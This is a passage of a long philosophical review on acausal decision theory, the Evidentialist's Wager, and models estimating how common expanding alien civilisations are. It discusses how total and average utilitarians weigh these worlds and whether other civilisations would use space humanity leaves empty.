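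Average utilitarians behave oddly in a different way. Suppose humanity has an even chance of surviving long enough for 200 trillion people to live, and otherwise stops at 200 billion. An average utilitarian can choose between a coupon that pays £1 if humanity survives and one that pays £1 if an unrelated coin lands heads. Both are equally likely to pay, but a pound raises the average a thousand times more in the smaller population, where only the coin coupon can pay. The coin coupon is therefore worth about 500 times as much to this agent. Armstrong attributes this preference, which makes the agent seem to expect extinction, to average utilitarianism itself rather than to any belief about humanity's survival.

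ADT also gives a causal decision theorist no reason to count the other copies' tickets. But few people are completely certain of causal decision theory, and those who are uncertain may have a reason to act as if it were false.

### The Evidentialist's Wager

*The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) begins with an altruistic version of Newcomb's problem called Moral Newcomb. Box A contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B contains ten doses if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only box B, and nothing otherwise. The table shows the number of lives saved.

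| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| **Take box B only** | 10 | 0 |
| **Take both boxes** | 11 | 1 |

As in the original problem, CDT recommends taking both boxes, which here saves one extra life, and EDT recommends taking only box B. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the agent can expect to save 9.9 lives by taking only box B and 1.1 by taking both, so by EDT's standard, taking only box B is better by 8.8 lives.

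The argument for taking only box B has three premises. First, nobody should be certain that EDT is wrong, because informed philosophers still disagree about decision theory. Second, the universe probably contains many agents who resemble us and face similar choices. Third, when we are unsure which theory is correct, we should hedge by giving extra weight to a theory under which more is at stake.

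Taking only box B is evidence that similar agents elsewhere do the same and find their boxes full, so for an altruist who follows EDT, the stakes grow with the number of such agents. Under CDT, the choice affects only the boxes in front of the person choosing, so one life is at stake however many other agents there are. MacAskill and colleagues conclude that altruists should usually act on EDT even if they think CDT is much more likely to be correct. The same argument applies to other theories that give weight to correlations with distant agents, but not to a selfish person, who gains nothing from cures elsewhere.

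Hedging is the most debatable premise. Suppose the opaque box contains a million doses or nothing, depending on the prediction, and the other box contains a stick of gum. CDT still recommends taking both, but most people would not want to risk a million lives for some gum. Now suppose the other box is certain to contain a million doses, and the opaque box contains either another million doses and the gum or nothing, depending on the prediction. Under EDT, the choices now differ by little more than the gum, while under CDT they differ by a million lives, so it seems better to take both boxes. MacAskill and colleagues report an experiment in which people were more likely to take a single box when more was at stake under EDT.

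They also imagine a book from the distant future that proves which decision theory is correct and costs $5. In Moral Newcomb, it seems reckless not to buy it. Yet whichever theory is correct, buying the book and then choosing as that theory recommends is $5 worse than making the same choice without the book. If it is sensible to buy the book, we must sometimes take our uncertainty about decision theory into account.

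But an agent who hedges needs a rule for doing so, and can be uncertain which rule to use. One option is to follow the theory the agent finds most probable, without hedging. Choosing between such rules would require a further rule, and so on without end. MacAskill and colleagues call this a major challenge and do not claim to have solved it, so their conclusion assumes that hedging is right.

### How many agents are enough

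Suppose an agent can cooperate with *N* distant agents by giving up *c* locally, measured in whatever it values. Each distant agent faces the same choice, and each one's cooperation is worth *b* to the first agent. The first agent's own cooperation raises the probability that each of the others cooperates by *r*, the strength of the correlation. A machine that always cooperates would add nothing to the agent's reason to cooperate, no matter how often their choices matched, because the machine would cooperate either way.

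If CDT is correct, cooperating is worth −*c*. If EDT is correct, it is worth *Nrb* − *c*. An agent with credence *p* in EDT, and the rest in CDT, can weight the two values accordingly:

*p*(*Nrb* − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(−*c*) = *pNrb* − *c*.

The agent should therefore cooperate if *N* is greater than *c*/(*prb*). With 1% credence in EDT, a correlation of 0.1, a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, the threshold is 1/(0.01 × 0.1 × 2) = 500 agents. If the correlation were 0.001, the threshold would be 50,000.

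The threshold is slightly different in Moral Newcomb because the predictor already gives EDT a reason to take one box. With 1% credence in EDT and 99% in CDT, 99 lives must be at stake under EDT to balance the one life at stake under CDT. The agent's own boxes account for 8.8 of these. If taking one box makes each similar agent 1% more likely to do so, each adds 0.088 lives, and 1,025 such agents supply the remaining 90.2. MacAskill and colleagues cite an estimate that 10^16 people could live on Earth in the future. If only one in a billion of them faced a similar choice, that would be 10 million people, so the wager might work even without counting agents in distant galaxies.

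Some agents might be anti-correlated with us and tend to choose the opposite. These agents subtract from *N*, and they would cancel out the positively correlated agents if the two groups were exactly the same size. MacAskill and colleagues think this would be a remarkable coincidence. They expect positive correlation to be more common, since each of us knows of at least one agent who reasons as we do. If anti-correlated agents were the majority, EDT would recommend taking both boxes, and the stakes would still be higher under EDT.

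The positively correlated and anti-correlated agents are almost certainly unequal in number, but an agent with no idea which group is larger would expect them to balance. The wager requires at least a slight lean in one direction. With 10,000 agents, for example, the threshold of 500 is met if only 52.5% of them are positively correlated and the rest are equally strongly anti-correlated.

*Three wagers for multiverse-wide superrationality* (Treutlein, 2018) outlines three wagers for letting "multiverse-wide superrationality", an earlier name for ECL, influence what we do. Such wagers can arise at several points in the formula above. It multiplies the number of agents, the strength of correlation and the credence in EDT, so the cases in which these are high dominate the calculation. For instance, if the correlation is equally likely to be 0.2 or zero, the threshold is still 500, and the whole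 expected benefit comes from the case in which it is 0.2. An agent may therefore have reason to act as if the universe is large, correlations are strong and EDT is correct, while doubting each of these claims.

### Do EDT and CDT share a scale?

The calculation assumes that a life saved counts equally under both theories. Such comparisons are difficult between moral theories. For example, there is no obvious way to decide whether breaking a promise is worse according to one theory than letting someone die is according to another. MacAskill and colleagues argue that decision theories are easier to compare, because EDT and CDT use the same values and differ only in the probabilities they multiply them by.

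MacAskill and colleagues use an example to show that their scale can favour CDT. This answers the worry that the scale favours EDT from the start, just as making total and average utilitarianism agree about a world with one person would give total utilitarianism higher stakes in every larger world. In the example, box A contains $10,000 for charity, and box B contains $20,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only box B. An evil twin, whose choice always matches the agent's, faces the same problem with half the money and gives the proceeds to a cause that does as much harm per dollar as the charity does good. By CDT's standard, taking both boxes is better by $10,000. By EDT's, taking only box B would be better by $9,600 without the twin, but the twin's donation reduces this to $4,800.

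This shows that the scale doesn't guarantee a win for EDT. However, MacAskill and colleagues expect such cases to be very rare once there are many correlated agents, so EDT would still almost always win. Someone confident in CDT might object that a consideration they regard as irrelevant should not prevail just because there is a lot of it, but that is a reason to doubt hedging rather than the scale.

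### Infinite worlds

A commenter on the forum post *Request for input on multiverse-wide superrationality (MSR)* worried that the argument for ECL needs a universe big enough to contain many similar agents but not so big that the sums become infinite. The commenter thought a single universe or an infinite multiverse was more likely than anything in between.

Armstrong observes that SIA fails when the expected number of observers is infinite, while ADT can still work if utilities are bounded or there are finitely many options. For a total utilitarian, having finitely many options is not enough, because if infinitely many copies buy a winning ticket, their total gain is infinite whether they pay 10p or 90p. Similarly, EDT seems unable to distinguish infinitely many agents who save ten lives each from infinitely many who save one each.

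A possible solution is to compare acts over larger and larger regions centred on the person choosing. Under a rule that MacAskill and colleagues call Expected Catching Up, one act is better than another if its expected value is higher in every region beyond a certain size. If positively correlated agents outnumber anti-correlated ones in all sufficiently large regions, the stakes under EDT grow without limit as the region expands, while those under CDT stay the same. Any credence in EDT above zero is then enough for its recommendation to prevail. The choice of a common scale for the two theories also stops mattering, because a large enough region outweighs any fixed exchange rate between them.

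However, this rule makes value depend on where people are. Suppose we rearranged the people in an infinite world so that those saved by anti-correlated agents were closer to us than those saved by correlated ones. The rule could then favour taking both boxes, although the same people would exist with the same welfare. That conflicts with the Pareto principle, which implies that two worlds are equally good if they contain the same people and each is equally well off in both. Amanda Askell has shown that anyone who accepts Pareto and some other plausible assumptions must conclude that many infinite worlds cannot be compared. MacAskill and colleagues therefore claim only that those who want to avoid widespread incomparability will probably hold a view that supports the wager.

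If the number of correlated agents is infinite, the remaining unknown is their density in space, which affects how much weight each hypothesis about civilisations should get in a decision.

### Long odds

Even with finite numbers, the wager can look like fanaticism, the willingness to give up almost anything for a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. At the threshold of 500 agents, cooperating has a 99% chance of losing 1 and a 1% chance of gaining 99. If the credence in EDT were one in a trillion, the same reasoning would still favor cooperating if there were more than 5 trillion agents. In an infinite universe, Expected Catching Up favors cooperating at any credence above zero.

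The usual defence is that EDT is not a one-in-a-trillion possibility. It has serious academic supporters, and someone who acts on a 20% credence in it accepts odds no worse than people accept in many ordinary decisions. This is a good defence for moderate credences, but it makes the argument depend on how plausible EDT is, which the wager was supposed to make less important.

Cooperation can be likely to succeed even when the correlation with each agent is weak. If one's choice has an independent 10% chance of swaying each of 500 agents, it will almost certainly sway between 30 and 70 of them. If there is instead a 10% chance that it sways all 500 and a 90% chance that it sways none, the expected number is still 50, but it will most likely sway no one. Anyone who dislikes risk will prefer the first situation. Uncertainty about EDT is always of the second kind, because if EDT is wrong, it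 is wrong for every agent in the universe. Adding more agents therefore doesn't reduce this risk.

### When the effects could be good or bad

So far we have assumed that *b* is positive. But we know very little about what distant agents value or what their choices lead to, and we may be unable to assign even a rough probability to their doing good rather than harm. Philosophers call this deep uncertainty, and they often represent it with a range of expected values rather than a single one.

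Michael St. Jules argues that deep uncertainty about an action's distant effects makes its overall value deeply uncertain too. In his example, an agent gives a 10% probability to having influence over distant agents through correlation. If it has that influence, the expected value of some action lies anywhere between −5 × 10^50 and 10^51. If it doesn't, the expected value is 10^20. Weighting these values by their probabilities gives an overall range of about −5 × 10^49 to 10^50. The local benefit of 10^20 is too small to determine whether the action is good or bad.

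Adding more agents makes it less clear whether to cooperate, although large numbers were supposed to strengthen the case for cooperation. Suppose the benefit from each distant agent's cooperation could be anywhere from −1 to 2, with the other numbers as before. With 500 agents, the value of cooperating lies between −1.5 and 0. With 5,000 agents, it lies between −6 and 9.

St. Jules adds that an agent with precise probabilities has the opposite problem. It would be suspicious if the good and bad distant effects cancelled out almost perfectly, and any slight reason to expect more of one than the other is multiplied across the whole universe. The agent always has an answer, though it may be based on a guess.

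It would be a mistake to assume that we have no influence through correlation just because we couldn't otherwise know what to do. By the same reasoning, we could ignore anything that makes a decision difficult, including the long-term causal effects of ordinary actions, which are also deeply uncertain. It is better to ask which agents the uncertainty comes from. Exact copies in the same situation want what we want, and if saving a life is good here, it is good there too. It is much less clear whether our influence through agents who merely resemble us is good or bad, because they may have different values and act in circumstances we can't imagine.

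## How common civilisations are

The number of agents who choose as we do depends largely on how often planets produce civilisations. More civilisations also leave less space for each, so we need to compare possible worlds by their decision weights. A world's decision weight is its prior probability multiplied by the number of our copies in it and by how much each copy can change.

### Hard steps, habitable planets and expansion

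Life on Earth went through several stages before it produced us, and some of them may have been very unlikely. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) calls a step hard if it takes much longer on average than a planet stays habitable. If a planet is habitable for a time *T* and a hard step takes *a* on average, the chance of completing the step while the planet is habitable is about *T*/*a*. When *n* such steps must follow one another, the chance of completing them all is proportional to *T*^*n*. A planet that stays habitable ten times as long is therefore ten times as likely to complete one hard step, and a million times as likely to complete six. Biologists use the same model for cancer, which typically needs six or seven rare mutations in a single cell.

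The model also gives a way to estimate *n* from Earth's history. On planets that succeed, each hard step takes *T*/(*n* + 1) on average, however difficult it is, and the time left at the end has the same average. Earth should be habitable for complex life for about 5.4 billion years, with 1.1 billion still to go, which suggests about four hard steps. But life appeared within roughly 0.4 billion years of Earth becoming habitable, which suggests about twelve. Hanson and colleagues settle on a middle estimate of at least six, though one planet's history is weak evidence.

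The number of suitable planets is also uncertain. The Center on Long-Term Risk study mentioned earlier uses an estimate of 10^19 rocky planets around stars broadly like the Sun in a region the size of our observable universe, and 50 times as many around red dwarfs, which are small, dim stars that can last for 20 trillion years. If red dwarf planets can support advanced life, most civilisations will probably arise there in the distant future, because life there has much more time to complete the hard steps. But a planet has to orbit close to a red dwarf to stay warm, which exposes it to flares and can leave one side permanently facing the star.

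Finally, we don't know what share of civilisations expand into space, or how fast. A civilisation that expands at nearly the speed of light arrives soon after its light does, so few observers would ever see one coming. The share that expand could be tiny everywhere for the same reason. A comment on *Kipping on Grabby Aliens* suggests that one unusually early civilisation might prevent others within a huge volume from expanding.

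### A wide prior and an empty sky

The Drake equation is the traditional way to estimate the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy. It multiplies seven factors, including the rate at which stars form, the fraction of suitable planets on which life begins and how long civilisations last. Optimistic guesses about these factors imply that the galaxy contains many such civilisations, and the conflict between that prediction and our failure to detect any is the Fermi paradox. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that the paradox arises from using single numbers for factors whose values nobody knows.

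"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives an example in which the chance that a star has a civilisation is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If we set every factor to its average of 0.1, one star in a billion has a civilisation. A galaxy of 100 billion stars then has 100 civilisations on average, and the chance that it has none is less than 10^−43. If we instead draw the nine factors at random, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time. The average is still 100, but a minority of very crowded galaxies account for much of it.

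The real uncertainty is far wider, mainly because we know so little about how life begins. Sandberg and colleagues argue that the rate at which life begins could plausibly vary over 200 orders of magnitude. They model it as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude and a generous median of one origin of life per habitable planet. This gives an average of 27 million detectable civilisations in our galaxy but a median of 0.32, and a 38% probability that we are alone in the observable universe. That probability is still 32% if every other factor takes its most optimistic published value.

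Seeing no other civilisations makes it more likely that we are alone, but how much more depends on what we think we would have seen if they existed. Finding no signals from a thousand nearby stars raises the probability that we are alone in the observable universe only from 38% to 39%. A survey of 100,000 galaxies found none in which a civilisation was using more than 85% of the starlight. This raises the probability to 54%, assuming a 50% chance that such civilisations are possible and, if they are, a 1% chance that any given civilisation becomes one. If we assume that nobody has ever settled our part of the galaxy, the probability rises to 85%. Most of the change is in the estimate of how likely life is to begin, because that was the most uncertain factor to start with.

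### Giving weight to the number of copies

These probabilities are not adjusted for how many copies of us each hypothesis implies. Finnveden made this adjustment in a 2019 calculation, and the Center on Long-Term Risk study later replicated his main results. He started from a prior like Sandberg and colleagues', but made it more pessimistic by setting the median estimate of how often life arises to one in 10^100 planets.

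Let *f* be the fraction of Earth-like planets that produce an expanding civilisation. Finnveden estimated that there are *N* = 1.74 × 10^16 planets from which such a civilisation could already have reached us at 80% of the speed of light. The chance that none did is (1 − *f*)^*N*, or approximately *e*^(−*Nf*). If *f* were 10^−15, we would expect 17 arrivals by now, and the chance of none would be about one in 36 million. If *f* were 10^−20 or 10^−100, we would almost certainly see no arrivals. We can therefore rule out high values of *f* because none have arrived, but we can't use this to distinguish low values from extremely low ones.

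For a given share of civilisations that expand, the number of copies of us is proportional to *f*, so each value of *f* gets a weight of *f* × *e*^(−*Nf*), multiplied by its prior probability. The prior is so broad that neighbouring orders of magnitude are about equally likely, so the weight is greatest near *f* = 1/*N*, where we would expect one expanding civilisation to have reached us. Finnveden's median is slightly lower, at 3.9 × 10^−17, where we would expect 0.7 arrivals and the chance of an empty sky is about one half. Replacing his pessimistic median for the origin of life with the generous one barely changes the result, because almost all the weight lies in a narrow range that both priors treat as possible.

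Finnveden then simulated how civilisations would spread, using 100,000 points to represent some 400 billion galaxies. With *f* at its median, ships leaving Earth now would be the first to reach only 0.5% of the space within their range. The figure rises to 5% when averaged over all the values of *f*, because the lower values leave us much more space. This share doesn't depend on how fast the ships travel, as long as they can stop to refuel and speed up again. If every civilisation's ships were ten times as fast, a thousand times as many planets could have sent ships here, so the estimate of *f* would be a thousand times lower. But our own ships could also reach a thousand times as much space, so the two effects cancel.

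As in the ticket example, someone who accepts SIA treats these weights as probabilities. A total utilitarian who follows UDT or EDT makes the same choices by counting the results once for each copy, though for EDT this holds only if the agent doesn't also use SIA.

### Similar agents on different planets

Armstrong pointed out a limit to this agreement in a comment on Finnveden's calculation. Suppose one theory implies that life is certain to arise on planets almost exactly like Earth and never arises anywhere else, while a rival theory gives every planet a 50% chance of life. SIA favours the first theory by two to one, since a planet like ours is twice as likely to have people on it under that theory. The first theory may deserve a low prior because it is contrived, but SIA itself doesn't penalise it for leaving every other kind of planet empty.

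A total utilitarian who uses ADT also cares about agents who reason as we do but evolved in different circumstances. Suppose one planet in a million is almost exactly like Earth, and an agent on any other planet counts for a tenth as much as a copy of us because its choices are less closely linked to ours. Per million planets, the first theory implies one copy. The second implies half a copy and nearly 500,000 other agents, together worth about 50,000 copies. Before considering the empty sky, ADT would therefore favour the second theory by about 50,000 to one.

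These odds depend heavily on the figure of a tenth, and if Soto is right, there may be no fact about what that figure should be. The calculations by Finnveden and the Center on Long-Term Risk count only copies. Leaving out similar agents doesn't affect the odds if including them would multiply the weight of every world by the same amount, but in Armstrong's example it clearly would not.

### A fuller model of expanding civilisations

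The Center on Long-Term Risk study, by Tristan Cook, treats eight quantities as unknown. Four describe how hard it is for a civilisation to arise: the number of hard steps, how long they take, how much time the easier steps add, and the chance of passing any step that a planet can attempt only once. Two more are the longest time any planet stays habitable and how hostile the early universe was to life. The last two are the share of civilisations that expand and how fast they do so.

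For each combination of values, the model first calculates when civilisations would arise if none got in another's way. It then works out how much space the expanding ones have filled by each date, and removes any civilisation that would have arisen inside that space. What matters for our choices is the number of remaining civilisations like ours. These have arisen 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, on a planet with about 4.5 billion habitable years behind it and one billion ahead, and they see no expanding civilisation in the sky. For a total utilitarian, the decision weight is then:

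prior probability × share of civilisations that expand × number of civilisations like ours × volume each ends up with.

Cook leaves out copies whose civilisations never expand, because they control so little by comparison, and copies in short-lived simulations. The formula assumes that our choices now can still affect an expanding civilisation's values much later, and by an amount proportional to its size. If the effects of our choices faded before expansion began, copies in civilisations that never expand would matter just as much.

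For an average utilitarian, the same improvement is worth less in a more populous universe. Cook assumes that expanding civilisations create people in proportion to the space they hold, so he divides the weight by the total volume they hold.

The table shows the weight on our being alone in the observable universe under three priors that differ in the expected number of hard steps. For comparison, it also shows the probabilities under SIA and under SSA with a reference class of observers in civilisations that have not expanded.

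| | Few hard steps | Balanced | Many hard steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarian's decision weight | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Average utilitarian's decision weight | 70% | 89% | 94% |
| Probability under SIA | below 0.1% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |
| Probability under SSA | 64% | 85% | 92% |

Suppose we must choose between preparing for neighbours and making plans that pay off only if we are alone. Suppose also that success with either would improve what our civilisation does with its space by the same proportion. A total utilitarian and an average utilitarian can then disagree about which to choose, even if they agree on every probability. The total utilitarian should prepare for neighbours unless the other plans are about 500 times as effective, while under the balanced prior the average utilitarian should choose the other plans unless preparing for neighbours is about eight times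 as effective.

The total utilitarian should still not expect a very crowded universe. Cook finds that the weight centres on about 40 expanding civilisations per affectable volume, the region that a civilisation starting now could still influence. This volume is about 4.5% of the observable universe, so a region the size of the observable universe would contain roughly 900 expanding civilisations.

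Two of Cook's example worlds show how a world's weight in decisions can differ from its probability. The first, which makes our observations especially likely under both SIA and SSA, has 7,000 expanding civilisations per observable universe, and one from Earth would control only about 0.1% of the space we could reach at the speed of light. The second, on which a total utilitarian should bet heavily, has only 150 such civilisations per observable universe, and one from Earth would control 31% of that space. A believer in SIA should also take these stakes into account, and so may think the first kind of world more likely while planning mainly for the second.

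The share of civilisations that expand also differs, at 2.5% in the first world and 90% in the second. If few civilisations expand, many more can exist without filling the sky, so SIA favours a low share. This advantage cancels out in the decision weight because each copy's civilisation is less likely to expand.

### Why total and average utilitarians disagree

A much smaller model gives the same pattern. In a volume that one civilisation could fill, an average of *n* expanding civilisations arise, all at the same time and at random places. Where they meet, they divide the space equally. The chance that none arises is *e*^(−*n*), so civilisations fill, on average, a fraction 1 − *e*^(−*n*) of the space, and each gets that fraction divided by *n*.

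The number of copies is proportional to *n*. A total utilitarian multiplies *n* by what each copy's civilisation gets, which gives 1 − *e*^(−*n*) again. An average utilitarian then divides by all the space that civilisations fill, which is also 1 − *e*^(−*n*), and gets 1 for any *n*. The table shows the factor by which each utilitarian multiplies the prior probability.

| Civilisations per volume (*n*) | Share each gets | Total utilitarian | Average utilitarian |
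|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | almost all | 0.001 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 95% | 0.095 | 1 |
| 1 | 63% | 0.63 | 1 |
| 10 | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 1 |

While space is mostly empty, an extra civilisation takes almost no room from the others, so the weight a total utilitarian gives a world rises in proportion to *n*. Once space is full, more civilisations only divide the same volume into smaller pieces, so the weight levels off. Suppose *n* has a 90% chance of being 0.001 and a 10% chance of being 10. A total utilitarian gives the world where *n* is 10 over 99% of the weight, while an average utilitarian gives it 10%.

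Both the total and the average utilitarian give less weight to crowded worlds after seeing an empty sky, because fewer civilisations in those worlds would see one. The total utilitarian's weight therefore centres on a moderate number of neighbours, while the average utilitarian's shifts further towards being alone. Cook's balanced prior gives about even odds that fewer than one civilisation would arise per observable universe, but the average utilitarian ends up with 89% of the weight on being alone.

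The timing of civilisations also matters, although the small model leaves it out. If red dwarf planets will produce most civilisations in the distant future, civilisations like ours are a small fraction of the total, so an average utilitarian should give that world less weight. They should give relatively more weight to a world where those planets are barren and we are alone.

### Conflict and trade

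So far we have assumed that neighbours divide space peacefully, but in one of Cook's toy models they may fight over the whole region. The winner gets all the space it could have filled alone, and the others lose everything. Cook finds that if war is likely enough, a total utilitarian should act as though there were no neighbours.

This reversal seems to depend on a flaw in how the model calculates a civilisation's chance of winning. The model divides the civilisation's volume by the average fraction of space that civilisations fill. In a world with one expanding civilisation per thousand affectable volumes, this gives a "chance" of about 1,000, which greatly inflates the weight of nearly empty worlds. If we cap the chance at 1, war matters much less. At 80% of the speed of light, a lone civilisation can fill about half (0.8³) of its affectable volume, so a war among many neighbours would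 waste the other half. This would reduce the total utilitarian's odds in favour of neighbours from about 500 to 1 to about 250 to 1. War would reverse these odds only if it also destroyed nearly everything the winner gained.

Cook finds that an average utilitarian civilisation should act as though there are many neighbours if it expects very profitable trades. In such a trade, it would spend resources on something its neighbours want, and they would improve lives in return. In one version of Cook's model, trades with 37% of the neighbours' volume would achieve more than the civilisation could by spending the same resources itself, and trades with 14% would achieve at least twice as much. In a more favourable version, these figures are 90% and 82%.

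We can use the weights in the earlier table to estimate how profitable trade would have to be. If neighbours multiplied what a civilisation could achieve by the same factor in every world that had them, that factor would have to exceed about 2 under the prior with few hard steps, 8 under the balanced prior and 16 under the prior with many. A factor of 2 doesn't seem far-fetched, but 16 would require neighbours who could do a great deal for us while giving up little themselves.

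Contact is probably hundreds of millions of years away, and a civilisation that old could work out these results for itself. Cook thinks they matter now mainly because humanity may hand control to an artificial general intelligence whose values and commitments never change. Its designers might then be able to reduce the risk of conflict with other civilisations.

### Did humanity arrive early?

Hanson and colleagues conclude that we have neighbours. They argue from when we arrived, and don't weigh worlds by what our choices can achieve. If a civilisation needs several hard steps to arise, and some planets stay habitable much longer than Earth, most civilisations should arise long after ours. They calculate that over 99% should arise later than today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

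"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" explains our early arrival by a deadline. If expanding civilisations will soon fill the universe, any civilisation that sees an empty sky must have arisen before then, so our early date is no longer surprising. When fitted to the evidence, this model implies that expanding civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume and that we could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. In the model, we see none of them because they expand so fast.

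Cook argues that this reasoning implicitly uses SSA, treating us as randomly drawn from observers in civilisations that have not expanded. But when Cook applies that rule to the full model, the balanced prior gives an 85% probability that we are alone, because our early date is also evidence for other explanations, such as fewer hard steps or no long-lived habitable planets.

Suppose, as a simplified case, that half of all planets stay habitable for 5 billion years and half for 100 billion, and that nothing prevents late civilisations from arising. With one hard step, a randomly chosen civilisation is already unlikely to arise about 4.5 billion years into its planet's life. The probability is about ten times lower than that with two hard steps, and about 150 times lower with three, because almost all civilisations then arise late on the long-lived planets. Our having arisen so early would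 therefore be strong evidence against many hard steps.

Cook also objects that Hanson and colleagues compare us with two different groups of civilisations. They use those on planets that last as long as Earth to estimate the number of hard steps, but those on all planets to judge that we are early. We are not especially early within the first group alone, and if we use only the second, our arrival date is evidence against the combination of many hard steps and long-lived planets that made us look early.

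Hanson (2022), in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, replies that the simplified case leaves out the deadline, so it only confirms that without one we must assume few hard steps or short-lived planets. Cook's full model does include a deadline, but Hanson objects that its priors already favour the other explanations. Their median for the longest habitable lifetime is about 10 billion years, although the median planet lasts 5,000 billion.

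When Cook uses a median of 500 billion years instead, the probability of being alone under SSA falls from 85% to about 58%. In another test, with broad priors and at least some planets habitable for 30 billion years or more, it is 59%. It falls to 40% if we assume only that we are not inside an expanding civilisation's territory, and allow that we might have missed one in the sky.

Hanson therefore seems right that a deadline remains a serious explanation, but our early appearance alone does not establish it. Discovering that red dwarf planets can support advanced life would help settle the question. It would give average utilitarians and people who accept SSA more reason to expect neighbours, but would make little difference to total utilitarians, who should already act as if they have neighbours.

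### Average utilitarians in a large population

Average utilitarians can also behave more like total utilitarians when many people exist whatever they do. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, call these people the background population. Suppose there are *Z* of them, with average welfare *c*, and we add *X* people with average welfare *x*. The overall average changes by:

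*X*(*x* − *c*)/(*X* + *Z*).

If *Z* is far larger than *X*, this is very close to *X*(*x* − *c*)/*Z*. Since *Z* is the same for every option, an average utilitarian will rank the options by *X*(*x* − *c*), which is the total amount by which the new people's welfare exceeds *c*. This is critical-level utilitarianism, and unlike ordinary average utilitarianism, it can give enormous importance to creating many good lives.

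Suppose 10 billion people have a welfare of 1. We can raise them all to 2, or create 10 billion more people with a welfare of 1.5. If nobody else exists, an average utilitarian prefers the first option, which gives an average of 2 instead of 1.25. If there is also a background population of a trillion with a welfare of zero, the averages become about 0.020 and 0.025, so the average utilitarian prefers the second option. Tarsney and Thomas think real background populations are large enough for this to matter. By a cautious estimate, at least 6.6 × 10^17 mammals have lived since the dinosaurs went extinct.

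Average and total utilitarians still disagree about how much weight to give a crowded universe. Within a single possible world, *Z* is the same for every option, so it doesn't affect their ranking. But *Z* is larger in worlds with more civilisations, so the same improvement changes the average less there. In the small model, this cancelled the advantage of having more copies.

It would not cancel if most of the population existed regardless of how many civilisations expanded. Cook assumes that expanding civilisations account for almost everyone, but wild animals might outnumber their members. Tarsney and Thomas imagine that a typical living planet produces 10^23 animals over its history, while a civilisation that spreads between the stars produces 10^35 individuals. On these figures, animals are the majority if fewer than one living planet in a trillion gives rise to such a civilisation.

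Counting animals could greatly reduce the weight an average utilitarian gives to being alone. Suppose life is common, but only one of the 10^18 living planets in our observable universe produces an expanding civilisation. Animals then outnumber that civilisation's members by a million to one, so its choices affect the average about a millionth as much as Cook's method implies. Weighting animals by their cortical neurons would weaken this effect but not remove it. A mouse has about 1/2,875 as many of these neurons as a human, so even if all the animals were mice, they would outweigh the civilisation by about 350 to one. If life itself is rare, there are few animals elsewhere and Cook's result stands. An average utilitarian therefore needs to know whether the hard step is the origin of life or a later one, as well as how many civilisations there are.

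An average utilitarian could avoid these complications by counting only individuals in the part of the universe they can still affect. Tarsney and Thomas object that this would sometimes require making the whole world worse in order to improve one's own part of it. It can also give people with identical values and information conflicting goals, only because they live at different times and so count different populations.

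Tarsney and Thomas assume CDT, under which everyone beyond our reach belongs to the background, and leave open how other decision theories would change their results. For an EDT agent, the people whose lives distant copies affect are not background, because what happens to them varies with the agent's choice. Doubling the size of the universe would double both the number of these people and the number of everyone else, so *X* and *Z* would grow together. Whether such an agent behaves like a critical-level utilitarian therefore depends on what fraction of all individuals their copies can affect, however large the universe is.

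## Whether others would use the space we leave empty

If expanding civilisations are as common as a total utilitarian should bet they are, humanity's extinction might not leave its part of the universe empty forever. That weakens Nick Bostrom's "astronomical waste" argument for preventing extinction, which is that if humanity dies out, it can't settle other galaxies, and all the lives they could have supported never happen. Tabarrok (2022), in *Parfit + Singer + Aliens = ?*, objects that most arguments of this kind rely on an unstated assumption that the universe will be morally empty if we don't survive. If another civilisation would take our place, most of what we gain by expanding is something that civilisation loses.

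Others had made similar remarks without working out the consequences. Riché (2025) collects these remarks in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, the first in a series of posts intended to quantify the question. The series rests on two hypotheses. The Civ-Saturation Hypothesis is that other civilisations will claim most of the resources in question whether or not humanity expands. The Civ-Similarity Hypothesis is that they would create about as much value from each unit of resources as our descendants would. If both hold, whether humanity expands matters little compared with what it does if it expands. Riché calls this combination the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis.

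### From a density to a share

The first hypothesis is about what to bet on when making a decision, so Riché needs a way to weigh possible worlds. His "decision relevance" is a more general version of the decision weight. On his account, an act never changes a possible world, only how likely each world is to be the actual one. The gain from an act is therefore the sum, over all worlds, of the change in each world's probability times that world's utility. Riché splits this sum into a part that depends on the act and a part that depends only on the world. The second part is the world's decision relevance. For someone who values resources in proportion to their amount, it is the same as the decision weight, except that it can count all correlated agents, not only copies, weighted by how strong the correlation is.

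The result depends on which agents count as correlated. Riché's *Other civilizations would recover 84+% of our cosmic resources* (2025) compares four versions of ADT that differ on this. An approximate copy is like an exact copy, except that its civilisation may have arisen at any date. A "shaper" belongs to the smallest group whose traits largely predict what a civilisation will do with space, which on Earth might mean the ten or ten thousand people with the most influence over AI.

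| Whose choices count | How weight changes with density, apart from the prior | Share others would use |
|---|---|---|
| Ours alone (CDT) | Highest if we are alone, then falls | Below 50% (Cook) or 1% (Finnveden) |
| Exact copies | Rises until space is nearly full, then falls because fewer copies see an empty sky | 84% (Cook) or 64% (Finnveden) |
| Approximate copies | Rises until space is full, then stays level | Probably higher |
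| Shapers | Rises until space is full, then stays level | Probably higher |

Riché relied on existing results rather than running simulations. He estimates what fraction of humanity's share would stay empty without us at each density, then averages these fractions using the decision weights. Finnveden's calculation implies that 36% of humanity's share would otherwise go unused, so others would take the remaining 64%. For the higher figure of 84%, Riché used a graph of Cook's results. He put the unused fraction at 18% by eye and at 16% by measuring areas in pixels, and kept the second number. The 84% therefore depends on his reading of the graph and on every assumption in Cook's model.

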